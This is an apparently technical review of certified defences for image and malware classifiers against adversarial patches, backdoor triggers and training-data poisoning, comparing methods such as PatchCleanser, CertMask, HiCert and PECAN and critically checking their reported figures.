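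*PatchCleanser* also describes a faster variant, challenger masking. When the current mask and a challenger mask give different labels, the defence applies both at once. If the new label matches the challenger's, the challenger replaces the current mask. Otherwise, the defence drops the challenger. Under two-mask correctness, the mask that hides the patch is kept in every comparison. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 71 predictions, 36 with one mask and up to 35 with two. The certified accuracy is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.

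### Accuracy and running time

With a vision transformer (ViT), PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, while the same network without a defence has 84.8% clean accuracy. PatchGuard's clean accuracy in this setting was 54.6%, so PatchCleanser certifies more images than PatchGuard classifies correctly when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser reaches 99.0% clean and 94.3% certified accuracy against a 0.4% patch, and 98.7% clean and 89.1% certified accuracy against a 2.4% patch.

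These results require much more computation. On one graphics processor, the undefended ViT took 16.7 milliseconds per ImageNet image and PatchCleanser took 672, about 40 times as long. Using only four masks cut PatchCleanser's time to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. With so few masks, each has to be 128 pixels wide, so one mask hides a third of the image and two can hide most of an object.

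The masks can also hide a small object completely, and certified accuracy is generally higher for large objects. It varies between classes, from 100% for hamsters to 4% for computer screens and the Appenzeller, a breed of dog. PatchCleanser certifies 20.5% of the images against a 112-by-112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

The defence needs different masks if the patch can take other shapes or if there is more than one patch. Six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels, from a thin strip to a square. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% for all these rectangles and 68.2% for the square alone. For two separate 1% patches, the defence has to use pairs of masks in each round, and the certificate has to check groups of four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for the two patches, compared with 63.2% for one 2% patch.

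### Why vision transformers suit masking

A ViT cuts the image into blocks, here 16 by 16 pixels, and uses self-attention to combine information from blocks anywhere in the image. It seems to lose less accuracy than a convolutional network when parts of the image are missing. Without a defence, the ViT in these tests was only 2.5 points more accurate on ImageNet than the ResNet. With PatchCleanser, its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%, compared with 53.0% for the ResNet.

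The difference between the ViT and the ResNet was larger when the networks were not trained on masked images. PatchCleanser normally trains its networks with Cutout, which here hides two random squares in each training image. Without Cutout, PatchCleanser certified 59.4% of the ImageNet images with the ViT and 41.6% with the ResNet. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 77.5% and 39.4%.

Self-attention may not be the whole explanation. ResMLP also works on separate blocks but has no self-attention. Without Cutout, it certified 53.1% on ImageNet, well above the ResNet, although it is less accurate than the ResNet when neither is defended. Pretraining may matter too. MAE is a transformer that first learns to fill in hidden parts of images. Zhou and colleagues tested single-mask detection on German traffic signs with a 16-pixel patch and certified 82.2% of the images with MAE, 59.1% with a plain ViT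 and 42.8% with a ResNet. All three classified at least 97.5% of the unaltered signs correctly. But on CIFAR-100, the plain ViT did slightly better than MAE.

Transformers also improved the older defences that classify narrow bands of the image. A transformer can skip blocks with no visible pixels, so each band takes less computation. In *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2023), Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues surveyed 17 certified patch defences and found that three transformer methods, Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP, had significantly improved on derandomized smoothing. But defences based on small regions still had only about 50 to 70% clean accuracy on ImageNet, because each prediction uses little of the image. PatchCensor and a second version of ViP instead give the transformer the whole image except one masked area, and they certify detection.

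### CertMask's single round

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CertMask*, try to recover the label without a second round. They arrange the masks so that at least $k$ of them hide the patch completely, wherever it is. A mask of width $M$ hides a patch of width $p$ only if the patch's centre lies in the middle $M - p$ pixels of the mask. To cover every position $k = ab$ times, they place these middle areas $a$ times as densely in one direction and $b$ times as densely in the other. For a square image of width $L$, this takes

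$$N = \left\lceil \frac{aL}{M - p} \right\rceil \left\lceil \frac{bL}{M - p} \right\rceil$$

masks. The network makes one prediction per mask. If all the labels agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree and some label occurs exactly $k$ times, it returns that one, on the assumption that it comes from the masks that hide the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

CertMask's number of predictions grows linearly with the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's grows quadratically in the worst case. This advantage is limited because challenger masking is also linear and CertMask uses many more masks. For the 2% patch on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues use 48-pixel masks with $k = 3 \times 2$. By their formula, every image needs $42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$ predictions, while PatchCleanser needs 36 if the first-round predictions agree and 1,296 at worst. Lyu and colleagues don't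 report running times.

Their main result is a 13.4-point gain in certified accuracy over PatchCleanser, from 62.1% to 75.5%, for a ViT on ImageNet with a 2% patch. They also report 77.6% for a 1% patch, compared with 66.4% for PatchCleanser, and 74.0% for a 3% patch, compared with 59.0%. On CIFAR-10, they report 97.7% for a 0.4% patch, compared with 94.3% for PatchCleanser, and 96.4% for a 2.4% patch, compared with 89.1%.

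These figures probably do not certify recovery. The paper's theorems concern where the masks must go and how many are needed, but none proves that the vote returns the true label. The vote can fail. Suppose $k = 1$ and an attacker adds a patch to a dog photograph that the network had labelled correctly under every mask. The one mask that hides the patch completely gives "dog", a neighbouring mask that hides most of it also gives "dog", and all the others give "cat". No label occurs exactly once, so CertMask returns "cat". The same can happen for larger $k$ whenever the true label occurs more than $k$ times.

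Single-mask labels don't contain enough information for any voting rule to solve this. Suppose an attacked image is labeled "dog" under one mask, "cat" under another and "fox" under the rest. It could be a dog photograph with the patch under the first mask, or a cat photograph with the patch under the second. Even if the network labels both original photographs correctly whenever one mask is applied, any rule that uses only the attacked image's labels must be wrong for at least one of them. Two-mask correctness excludes this case, because the two photographs are identical with both masks in place and must therefore get the same label.

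CertMask's results look more like detection rates. Against the 3% patch, CertMask certified 78.6% of the ImageNet images with one layer of masks, and the same percentage with six identical copies of that layer. This would be expected if the test only checks that every single-mask prediction is correct. Passing that check guarantees only detection. Minority Reports' best detection rate against the 2% patch, 74.3%, is also close to CertMask's 75.5%.

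The results for large patches also seem inconsistent. Lyu and colleagues report about 66.8% certified accuracy against a 130-pixel patch, but only 62% with 120-pixel masks. A mask that hides a 130-pixel patch must be larger than 130 pixels, and they found certified accuracy falls as masks grow.

### Certifying images whose masked predictions disagree

A single-mask detector normally cannot certify an image if even one masked prediction is wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 50 km/h speed limit sign that the network classifies correctly when unmasked but as 100 km/h under some masks. An attacker can place a patch in an area covered by one of those masks and try to make the network predict 100 under the other masks too. If this succeeds, all the predictions agree on the wrong speed and the detector raises no alert.

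Their method, HiCert, uses the confidence of the masked predictions to certify many such images. It raises an alert if any masked prediction disagrees with the ordinary prediction, or if any masked prediction has confidence below a threshold $\tau$. An image gets a certificate if

$$\text{for every mask } M: \quad \text{label}(x_{-M}) = y \ \ \text{or} \ \ \text{confidence}(x_{-M}) < \tau ,$$

where $x_{-M}$ is the image with mask $M$ applied.

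As in PatchGuard++'s proof, the mask that hides the patch gives the same label and confidence as before the attack. If that label is correct, it exposes any wrong ordinary prediction. HiCert also covers the case where that label is wrong, because its confidence is then below $\tau$, which triggers an alert too. For the speed sign, suppose the network reads 100 with at most 60% confidence whenever a mask misleads it. At $\tau = 0.8$, no patch can then cause a wrong reading without an alert. PatchGuard++ instead ignores low-confidence predictions.

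With MAE, 36 masks and a 2% patch on ImageNet, HiCert certifies 82.0% of the images at $\tau = 0.8$, counting only those the network classifies correctly. The same masks without a threshold certify 69.3%. The gain comes from many extra alerts. HiCert raises an alert on 48.6% of the correctly classified images when there is no attack, compared with 16.0% without a threshold. Zhou and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 82.5% for both, ignoring alerts. If alerts count as errors, HiCert's clean accuracy is 42.4%. Nearly half of its certified images already trigger an alert without a patch, so their certificates can be of little use to a system that has to act on its own.

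A threshold of 0.5 is a milder compromise. Certified accuracy is 77.9%, and clean accuracy with alerts counted as errors is 61.4%.

HiCert also certifies images that the network misclassifies. At $\tau = 0.8$, these certified images make up 11.9% of all the ImageNet images. This matters because an attacker may want to suppress an alert rather than change a label. For example, the network may misclassify a cliff warning as a sign lifting the speed limit, and the detector may flag the mistake. Without a certificate, a patch could remove the alert while keeping the wrong label. In one test on ImageNet, HiCert at $\tau = 0.8$ withstood real attacks on 94% of the images, compared with 67.2% for the detector without a threshold.

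Labels issued without an alert are also more reliable. On unaltered images, 97.5% of them were correct at $\tau = 0.8$, compared with 91.3% without a threshold. Zhou and colleagues argue that this suits a checkpoint, where staff could inspect whatever triggers an alert and check the rest less closely. Even at $\tau = 0.9$, some images remain uncertified. Many of them contain two objects from different classes, so hiding one makes the network confidently predict the other's class.

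### Current results side by side

In the table, an alert on an unaltered image counts as an error in clean accuracy. Clean and certified accuracy are therefore equal for a single-mask detector without a threshold, because both require that the network classify the image correctly and that no mask change the label. The detection figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who quote those for PatchCensor and ViP. The running times come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

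| Method and network | Guarantee | Images and patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ViT | Recovery | ImageNet, 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% | 36 to 1,296 predictions |
| PatchCleanser, ViT | Recovery | ImageNet, 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 36 to 1,296 predictions, about 0.67 s |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | Recovery | ImageNet, 2% | 81.6% | 53.0% | 36 to 1,296 predictions, about 0.57 s |
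| PatchCleanser, ViT | Recovery | CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 36 to 1,296 predictions |
| CertMask, ViT | Recovery claimed, no proof for the vote | ImageNet, 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1,176 predictions |
| CertMask, ViT | Recovery claimed, no proof for the vote | CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 704 predictions |
| PatchCensor, ViT | Detection | ImageNet, 2% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 0.92 s |
| ViP, MAE | Detection | ImageNet, 2% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 0.92 s |
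| Single masks, no threshold, MAE | Detection | ImageNet, 2% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 36 predictions |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.5$, MAE | Detection | ImageNet, 2% | 61.4% | 77.9% | 36 predictions, 0.16 s |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.8$, MAE | Detection | ImageNet, 2% | 42.4% | 82.0% | 36 predictions, 0.16 s |

PatchCleanser has the highest certified accuracy in the table among the methods with a proof of recovery. It also has higher clean accuracy than every detection method listed for ImageNet, because it resolves disagreements between masks instead of raising an alert.

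### Object detection and segmentation

According to the 2023 survey by Xiang and colleagues, high-performance patch defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as ordinary inference, which might rule them out for real-time systems such as self-driving cars. Such cars also need to locate objects, which classification certificates don't cover. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025) distinguishes three attacks on object detectors: hiding an object, creating a false one, and changing the label of a real one. The 2023 survey lists two certified defences for object detection, both against hiding attacks. DetectorGuard uses a PatchGuard classifier to raise an alert. ObjectSeeker masks the image and recovers the hidden object without an alert, with a loss of only about 1% in clean performance. Unlike the other masking defences, it works without advance knowledge of the patch's size or shape.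 For semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, Yatsura and colleagues published the first certified defence in 2022. It has versions based on small regions and on masking, but the survey rates its robustness and clean performance as low.

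## Why do these certificates not cover poisoned training data?

Every proof described so far starts from a trained network and covers changes to its input. An attacker who poisons the training data acts before there are any weights to verify.

To compare the guarantees, let $D$ now be a training set, and let $f_D(x)$ be the label that a network trained on $D$ gives to the input $x$. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, let the attacker add or delete up to $r$ training examples. The attacker can then choose any training set in

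$$B_r(D) = \{D' : |D \ominus D'| \le r\},$$

where $D \ominus D'$ contains the examples that are in one set but not in the other. Altering an example uses up two changes, one deletion and one addition. Robustness to backdoor attacks then means

$$\text{for every } D' \in B_r(D) \text{ and } x' \in S(x): \qquad f_{D'}(x') = f_D(x) .$$

A network trained on poisoned data must give the altered input the same label that a cleanly trained network gives the original.

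Evasion robustness is the special case with no poisoned examples ($r = 0$). $D$ is then the only possible training set, and the formula becomes $f_D(x') = f_D(x)$. This compares two outputs of the same network, so it holds or fails regardless of where the weights came from. If the attacker can poison the data but cannot change the test input, $S(x)$ contains only $x$, and the attack is called trigger-less.

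| Guarantee | What the attacker can change | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Test input | $f_D(x') = f_D(x)$ |
| Trigger-less poisoning | Training set | $f_{D'}(x) = f_D(x)$ |
| Backdoor | Both | $f_{D'}(x') = f_D(x)$ |

The definition assumes that training twice on the same data gives the same network, which developers can arrange by fixing the random seeds. It also assumes that the attacker cannot interfere with training itself.

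One might expect the first two guarantees in the table to add up to the third, but they don't. To get from the clean network's label to the poisoned network's label on an altered input, one needs

$$f_{D'}(x') = f_{D'}(x) = f_D(x) .$$

Robustness to trigger-less poisoning gives $f_{D'}(x) = f_D(x)$. The other equality requires the poisoned network $f_{D'}$ to be robust to evasion, which a certificate for the clean network $f_D$ doesn't guarantee. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned network behaves normally on clean inputs and a clean network would ignore the trigger, so the attack can succeed even when both guarantees hold.

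### Three training sets, one input

A small example shows what a certificate is worth in each situation. A network computes one score $m$ and predicts "positive" if $m$ is above zero. The input $x_1$ carries the content, and $x_2$ is a pixel that is normally black, with the value 0. The unaltered input is $(1, 0)$ and its correct label is positive. Suppose that clean data produce the network $m = x_1$, that a backdoor attack produces

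$$m = x_1 - 3\max(0,\, x_2 - 0.5),$$

and that trigger-less poisoning produces $m = x_1 - 2$. The table gives the score on the unaltered input and its range over two threat sets.

| Training data | Score at $(1, 0)$ | Both inputs can move by 0.3 | $x_2$ can take any value from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 |
| Backdoor attack | 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | −0.5 to 1 |
| Trigger-less poisoning | −1 | −1.3 to −0.7 | −1 |

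### A certified wrong label

After trigger-less poisoning, the example network gets the unaltered input wrong, and no change in either threat set corrects it. A verifier can therefore give a sound proof that the prediction is stable, but this means the network will keep giving the wrong answer.

On a labelled test set, this input would count as an error and not as a certified image. Such errors reveal the poisoning only if it affects enough test images to be noticeable. An attacker who wants one particular input misclassified can leave the test results almost unchanged. In use there are no labels, so the verifier would report a stable prediction.

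PatchGuard++ has the same weakness. If the poisoned network gives an unpatched image the same wrong label under every mask, the defence finds no disagreement between the masked predictions and returns that label without an alert.

### A planted trigger inside the threat set

The proofs for CROWN-IBP and PatchGuard++ hold for any weights, including poisoned ones. If a verifier certifies a clean input on the poisoned network and the trigger lies inside the threat set, the trigger cannot succeed on that input.

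In the example, setting $x_2$ to 1 triggers the backdoor and lowers the score at $(1, 0)$ to −0.5. The attack works, so no sound verifier can certify this input against changes to $x_2$. At $(2, 0)$ the lowest possible score is 0.5, so the trigger fails and a verifier can certify the input. The backdoor may greatly reduce the number of certificates, but it cannot make any of them false.

The PatchGuard++ proof also applies unchanged to a poisoned network if the trigger fits inside one window and the clean image passes the certification test on that network. The attacker can then cause an alert but not an undetected error.

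An evasion certificate covers a case that the backdoor definition does not. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* studies an attacker who tampers with the training code so that it creates poisoned examples while the network trains. The stored training set $D$ is unchanged, so a guarantee for changes to $D$ doesn't apply. An evasion certificate computed on the resulting weights is still valid.

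A proof also rules out more than a failed search for triggers does. Neural Cleanse, a detection tool, searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign every image to one class, and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a backdoor. The same study trained a backdoored ImageNet network to resist the patches this search finds. The tool then found a larger patch than it did for a clean network, so it missed the backdoor. The trigger still worked on 99.94% of images, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. A sound verifier whose threat set included the trigger could not have certified any image on which the trigger worked.

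### Triggers the threat set leaves out

The backdoor in the example responds only when $x_2$ exceeds 0.5. If both inputs can move by at most 0.3 from $(1, 0)$, no input in this smaller threat set activates it, and the backdoored network has exactly the same range as the clean one. Its certificate at $(1, 0)$ is correct, but setting $x_2$ to 1 still flips the prediction because that change is larger than 0.3.

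Whether a trigger counts as small depends on how the threat set measures size. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* planted single-pixel triggers in ImageNet networks. A certificate against patches covers such a trigger wherever it appears, but a certificate against faint perturbations doesn't cover it if the pixel has to change by more than $\epsilon$.

PatchGuard++ assumes one patch of limited size. A larger trigger can extend past every mask, and the visible part may be enough to activate the backdoor. Two small triggers in opposite corners are also outside the guarantee, since no mask covers both. If either one alone produces the attacker's class, all the masked predictions can agree on the wrong label and raise no alert. If the network responds only to both together, hiding one will probably restore the true class and raise an alert, but no certificate covers this case.

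Some triggers, such as a rare car colour or a particular name in a film review, occur naturally, so the attacker can wait for them instead of altering the input. In that case $x' = x$, and an evasion certificate gives no protection because it only covers changes to the input. If the network gives an image containing such a trigger the attacker's label, a verifier may certify that label as stable, as with trigger-less poisoning. PatchGuard++ can fail in the same way, because a mask that hides a tenth of a car leaves most of its colour visible.

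### Certified accuracy measured on a different network

In the example, the clean network has a certificate for $(1, 0)$ against any change to $x_2$ that the backdoored network lacks. Retraining on poisoned data therefore voids the old certificate, as any retraining does.

The same applies to published results, such as PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy on ImageNet. A company that trains the same kind of network on images from the web has to repeat the certification test on its own network. The new certificates will be valid for the images the company tests, but they won't cover larger triggers, or images outside the test set that a poisoned network gets wrong without any trigger.

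### Do robust networks stop backdoors?

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* claims that certified robustness also rules out equivalent backdoors. *PECAN* seems to contradict this, claiming that CROWN-IBP and PatchGuard++ "cannot defend against backdoor attacks" because they deal with the trigger but not with the poisoned data.

Both statements are true under their own definitions. The first is about a finished network and a trigger inside its threat set, where the certificate holds. *PECAN* requires the poisoned network to agree with a cleanly trained one. An evasion certificate cannot show this, even when it correctly rules out the trigger, because it gives no information about the clean network's label.

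Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni go further and say that their experiments break both defences, but their results support this much less clearly. They poisoned 0.2% of the training images in MNIST and in a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, then tested PatchGuard++ with a threshold of 0. Without a defence, the trigger caused errors on 84.9% of the MNIST images and 95.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the results with PatchGuard++.

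| Test images | Correct, no alert | Wrong, no alert | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset, with trigger | 0.30% | 1.64% | 98.07% |
| CIFAR-10 subset, clean | 77.18% | 4.49% | 18.33% |
| MNIST, with trigger | 4.77% | 0.76% | 94.47% |
| MNIST, clean | 38.71% | 0.45% | 60.84% |

PatchGuard++ turned nearly every successful attack into an alert, which is all that certified detection guarantees. On CIFAR-10, undetected errors were even rarer with the trigger than without it, although the two sets of test images may differ in their mix of classes. However, PatchGuard++ returned almost no correct labels for triggered images, and on MNIST it also raised alerts for most clean images. These results make it a poor defence in practice but do not make the certificates wrong.

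*PECAN* also tested CROWN-IBP on malware detection, with a trigger that changed up to three features of a program. The verifier covered all changes to up to three features, and the system abstained when the verifier found no proof. The system gave a wrong label without abstaining for 6.64% of the triggered malware, which the paper reports as the attack success rate. This rate must include programs that the network would have misclassified without the trigger, because the reported rates for correct labels, successful attacks and abstentions add up to 100%.

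If the verifier is sound, all of these errors are of that kind. The original program differs from the triggered one by at most three features, so it lies inside the threat set around the triggered program. A certificate for that set means the network gives both programs the same label. If that label is wrong, the network had already misclassified the original malware. The rate of wrong labels without abstention was similar, at 5.69%, on the clean test set, which also contains harmless software. The figures don't separate errors caused by poisoning from ordinary ones.

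### Poisoning that targets the certificates

An attacker can also use poisoning to make certificates unavailable. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) considers a system that verifies each prediction while in use and abstains if the proof fails, so that a person or a simpler program has to take over. The attacker wants the network to keep its certificates on ordinary images and lose them whenever a trigger appears.

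In the data-poisoning version of the attack, the victim trains the network and the attacker only contributes extra examples, equal to 1% of the clean training set. These examples carry the trigger but have no consistent label. The network's class scores for triggered images then tend to be close together, so small changes can alter the prediction and the margins are hard to certify.

The main experiments used MNIST, a small fully connected network and a white 4-by-4 square as the trigger. The table shows the share of predictions that a linear-bound verifier proved stable at $\epsilon = 0.02$. This share includes stable predictions that are wrong.

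| Training method | Clean images, unpoisoned network | Clean images, poisoned network | Triggered images, unpoisoned network | Triggered images, poisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| On attacked images | 92.1% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.3% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

Poisoning did not change the networks' accuracy on clean images, and a developer who tested them on such images would notice almost nothing. With CROWN-IBP training, the share of predictions without a certificate rises from 2.8% to 66.2% when the trigger is present. If every incoming image carried the trigger, reviewers who handle these abstentions would have about 24 times as much work. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes roughly 1,000 times as long as a network to classify an image, so even a modest rise in abstentions could overwhelm a review team.

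None of this breaks a certificate, and Lorenz and colleagues say that breaking a sound verifier's guarantee is mathematically impossible. The white square is far outside the small $\ell_\infty$ balls around the clean images, so the certificates for those images remain true. But it is wrong to assume that the certified share measured before deployment will also hold for the images the system receives later. Verifying each image during use avoids that mistake, but it creates the abstentions that the attacker wants.

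At larger radii, CROWN-IBP training led to a different failure. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the verifier proved 93.6% of the predictions on triggered images stable, almost as many as without poisoning. But the poisoned CROWN-IBP networks classified only 8.8% of triggered images correctly on average across the radii, about as well as guessing among ten digits. Many of the certified predictions must therefore be wrong. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that training on worst-case bounds rewards a stable answer so strongly that the network settles on an arbitrary one when the labels don't help. This is worse than losing the certificate for a system that abstains only when the proof fails, because the system returns a wrong label that it has certified as stable.

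The attack also worked on a convolutional network trained with CROWN-IBP to classify German traffic signs. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, poisoning lowered the certified share of triggered images from 73.4% to 32.2% and left the share for clean images at about 73%. A second verifier, DeepPoly, gave nearly the same results as the first on the MNIST networks. This agreement is weak evidence that the attack works against other kinds of verifier, since both use similar linear bounds.

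The 2021 paper's abstract attributes a drop of up to 95 percentage points to 1% poisoned data, but the 95-point drop in its results comes from a stronger attack, in which the attacker controls the whole training process, as a supplier of ready-made networks might. The resulting network classified 98.6% of the triggered images correctly, but the verifier could certify none of them at $\epsilon = 0.05$, compared with 94.1% of the clean ones. For data poisoning alone, the largest reported drop is about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%, in a separate experiment with apparently the same settings as the first row of the table, where the share fell only to 15.6%.

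The version published in 2023, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, states that poisoning 1% of the training data can make a network unavailable for up to 100% of inputs with the trigger. In the earlier results, poisoning removed every certificate only at radii of 0.04 and 0.05, for networks without certified training. Even without poisoning, at most 33.8% of the triggered images had a certificate at those radii.

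Existing backdoor defences did little against the attack. Neural Cleanse looks for a single target class, and this attack has none, so, as expected, it found nothing. Another detector, which compares how strongly a suspected trigger raises each class score, also missed the attack. Pruning did somewhat better. Removing the least active 75% of the neurons in one layer of an ordinarily trained MNIST network raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% the pruned network reached on clean images.

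## What does a certificate against poisoning and triggers together require?

A certificate against backdoor attacks has to cover every training set the attacker could have produced and every trigger they could then add to the input. There are too many of these training sets to train a network on each one. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) puts the number above $10^{30}$ when the attacker may alter 10 of 1,000 examples. Most certified defences therefore change how the model learns, so that a few poisoned examples can affect only a small, known part of it. Others leave training unchanged and bound the effect of poisoning on the weights.

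### One vote for each part of the training data

Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation (DPA), from 2021, splits the training set into $n$ parts, trains one network on each and returns the label with the most votes. A hash function assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so adding or deleting one doesn't move the others. Each such change therefore affects one network and at most one vote. As in derandomized smoothing, each lost vote can go to a rival, so a lead of more than $2r$ votes is safe against $r$ changes. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) reports that *finite aggregation*, a later version of DPA, improves on it modestly.

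DPA's guarantee covers only trigger-less poisoning. All $n$ networks receive the same test input, so a trigger can change many votes at once, including the votes of networks trained on clean data.

### How PECAN computes its guarantee

PECAN closes this gap by checking each network with an evasion verifier. For a given input, it works as follows:

1. Split the training data into $n$ parts with a hash function and train one network on each part.
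2. Run a verifier, such as CROWN-IBP, on every network to see whether a trigger could change its label.
3. Return the label that most networks predict.
4. Count the certified votes for that label ($N_1$) and for the runner-up ($N_2$). The networks without a certificate ($N_3$) count as abstaining.

The abstaining networks still vote in step 3, and their abstention only weakens the guarantee. The certified radius is the number of inserted or deleted training examples that the prediction can tolerate:

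$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{N_1 - N_2 - N_3 - t}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

To derive it, suppose that the attacker makes $r$ changes to the training set and adds a trigger. A network without a certificate could then return any label, so the proof gives all $N_3$ of these votes to the runner-up. Poisoning can reach at most $r$ of the other networks, and the proof gives the runner-up those votes too. The remaining networks have clean training data and a certificate, so their votes cannot change. The leading label keeps at least $N_1 - r$ votes and the runner-up gets at most $N_2 + N_3 + r$. The prediction is safe if

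$$N_1 - r \;\ge\; N_2 + N_3 + r + t ,$$

and solving for $r$ gives the formula. The term $t$ deals with ties, which PECAN resolves in favour of the class with the lower number. It is 1 if the runner-up has the lower number and 0 otherwise.

If 30 of 50 networks have a certificate for the leading label, 8 have one for the runner-up and 12 abstain, the formula gives $(30 - 8 - 12)/2 = 5$. After five changes the count could be 25 to 25, a tie that the leading label wins if it is the lower-numbered label. If it is the higher-numbered one, $t$ is 1 and the radius is 4.

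Altering an example counts as two changes, so a radius of 5 covers only two altered examples. A radius of 0 still guarantees robustness to triggers on unpoisoned data, and a negative result means no guarantee.

The formula published in *PECAN* can give too large a radius when there are more than two classes. It picks the runner-up by total votes but counts only that class's certified votes. Suppose class A has 20 certified votes, B has 5 uncertified votes and C has 4 certified votes. B is the runner-up, so $N_2 = 0$ and the radius is $\lfloor (20 - 0 - 5)/2 \rfloor = 7$. But a trigger could move B's five votes to C, and six poisoned networks could switch from A to C, which would then win by 15 to 14. Setting $N_2$ to the highest certified count of any class other than the winner fixes this and gives a radius of 5 here.

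In practice, the model's owner may have only the poisoned data and the triggered input. PECAN's guarantee still holds because its threat sets are symmetric. If $r$ changes can turn the clean training set into the poisoned one, $r$ changes can also turn it back. A certificate computed on the poisoned data therefore covers the unknown clean data, so the certified label is the one that an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given the clean input.

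### How much poisoning can it certify?

The radius cannot exceed half the number of networks, so a stronger guarantee requires more networks, each trained on less data. The table gives this limit for several ensembles in the experiments, assuming every network has a certificate for the same label. EMBER is a malware detection dataset with 600,000 training examples.

| Data | Networks | Training examples per network | Highest share of altered examples |
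|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 100 | 0.25% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 1.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.024% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 500 | 0.05% |
| EMBER | 200 | 3,000 | 0.008% |
| EMBER | 400 | 1,500 | 0.017% |

On CIFAR-10, even the larger ensemble could tolerate at most 25 altered images out of 50,000. In the MNIST ensemble of 3,000 networks, each network learns ten digits from about 20 images.

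Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni compared PECAN with their own earlier method, BagFlip, for triggers that change one feature of the test input, such as one pixel. They report higher certified accuracy for PECAN on all three datasets, with similar clean accuracy. On MNIST, PECAN's ensemble of 3,000 networks had higher certified accuracy at every level of poisoning when both methods used fully connected networks. When BagFlip used its original convolutional network, PECAN did better only when at most 0.63% of training examples were altered. Between 0.98% and 1.63%, BagFlip still certified some images while PECAN certified none. PECAN's guarantee covers more, though, because it holds even if the attacker inserts, deletes or completely rewrites training examples, whereas BagFlip's guarantee in this test holds only if the attacker changes no more than one feature of each poisoned example.

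Training the MNIST ensembles took 5 to 10.5 hours on one graphics processor, and the owner can reuse the networks for any number of inputs. Stronger verifiers are much slower. With α,β-CROWN and 100 residual networks, PECAN took 42 minutes to certify a single TinyImageNet image.

### PECAN against real attacks

The researchers also tested PECAN on data they had poisoned with two known attacks. BadNets adds small patches to training images. The explanation-guided backdoor attack, XBA, changes a few influential features in harmless programs so the network learns to associate those values with harmless software. The attacker then gives malware the same values.

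The paper reports that PECAN cut the attack success rate of BadNets from 90.24% to 0.67%, averaged over two datasets with very different results.

| Data and defence | Triggered: wrong label | Triggered: correct label | Triggered: abstains | Clean: correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset, none | 95.54% | 4.46% | | 89.74% |
| CIFAR-10 subset, Friendly Noise | 16.74% | 83.26% | | 86.02% |
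| CIFAR-10 subset, DPA | 6.21% | 24.60% | 69.19% | 70.00% |
| CIFAR-10 subset, PECAN | 0.87% | 22.86% | 77.27% | 69.60% |
| MNIST, none | 84.93% | 15.07% | | 92.61% |
| MNIST, Friendly Noise | 11.41% | 88.59% | | 85.33% |
| MNIST, DPA | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 74.92% |
| MNIST, PECAN | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 74.92% |

On triggered CIFAR-10 images, PECAN rarely returned a wrong label, but it abstained on about three quarters of them. Friendly Noise, a heuristic defence without a guarantee, labelled far more of the images correctly. PECAN's rates add up to 101%, so at least one of them must be slightly wrong.

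These figures are weak evidence for the certificate, because the BadNets tests used PatchGuard++ as the verifier. PECAN's proof requires that a trigger cannot change a certified network's vote. PatchGuard++ proves only that a wrong label comes with an alert, so the trigger may still change the vote. The threshold $\tau$ was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on MNIST. At 1, no masked prediction can raise an alert, and *PECAN* acknowledges that the method is then equivalent to DPA, so evasion certification contributes nothing to the MNIST result. The researchers chose both thresholds to maximise the gap between the rates of correct and wrong labels, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not measure that gap.

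In the XBA tests, PECAN used CROWN-IBP, which proves that the label is stable. The attacker altered 0.1% of the EMBER training set, or 600 programs, and the trigger changed up to three features. Attack success fell from 66.37% to 2.19% according to the paper's summary, but the starting figure in the detailed results is 67.16%.

| Defence | Triggered malware: wrong label | Triggered malware: correct label | Triggered malware: abstains | Clean test set: correct label |
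|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.16% | 32.84% | | 98.37% |
| Isolation Forest | 28.74% | 71.26% | | 94.16% |
| CROWN-IBP alone | 6.64% | 28.87% | 64.49% | 62.04% |
| DPA | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 79.06% |
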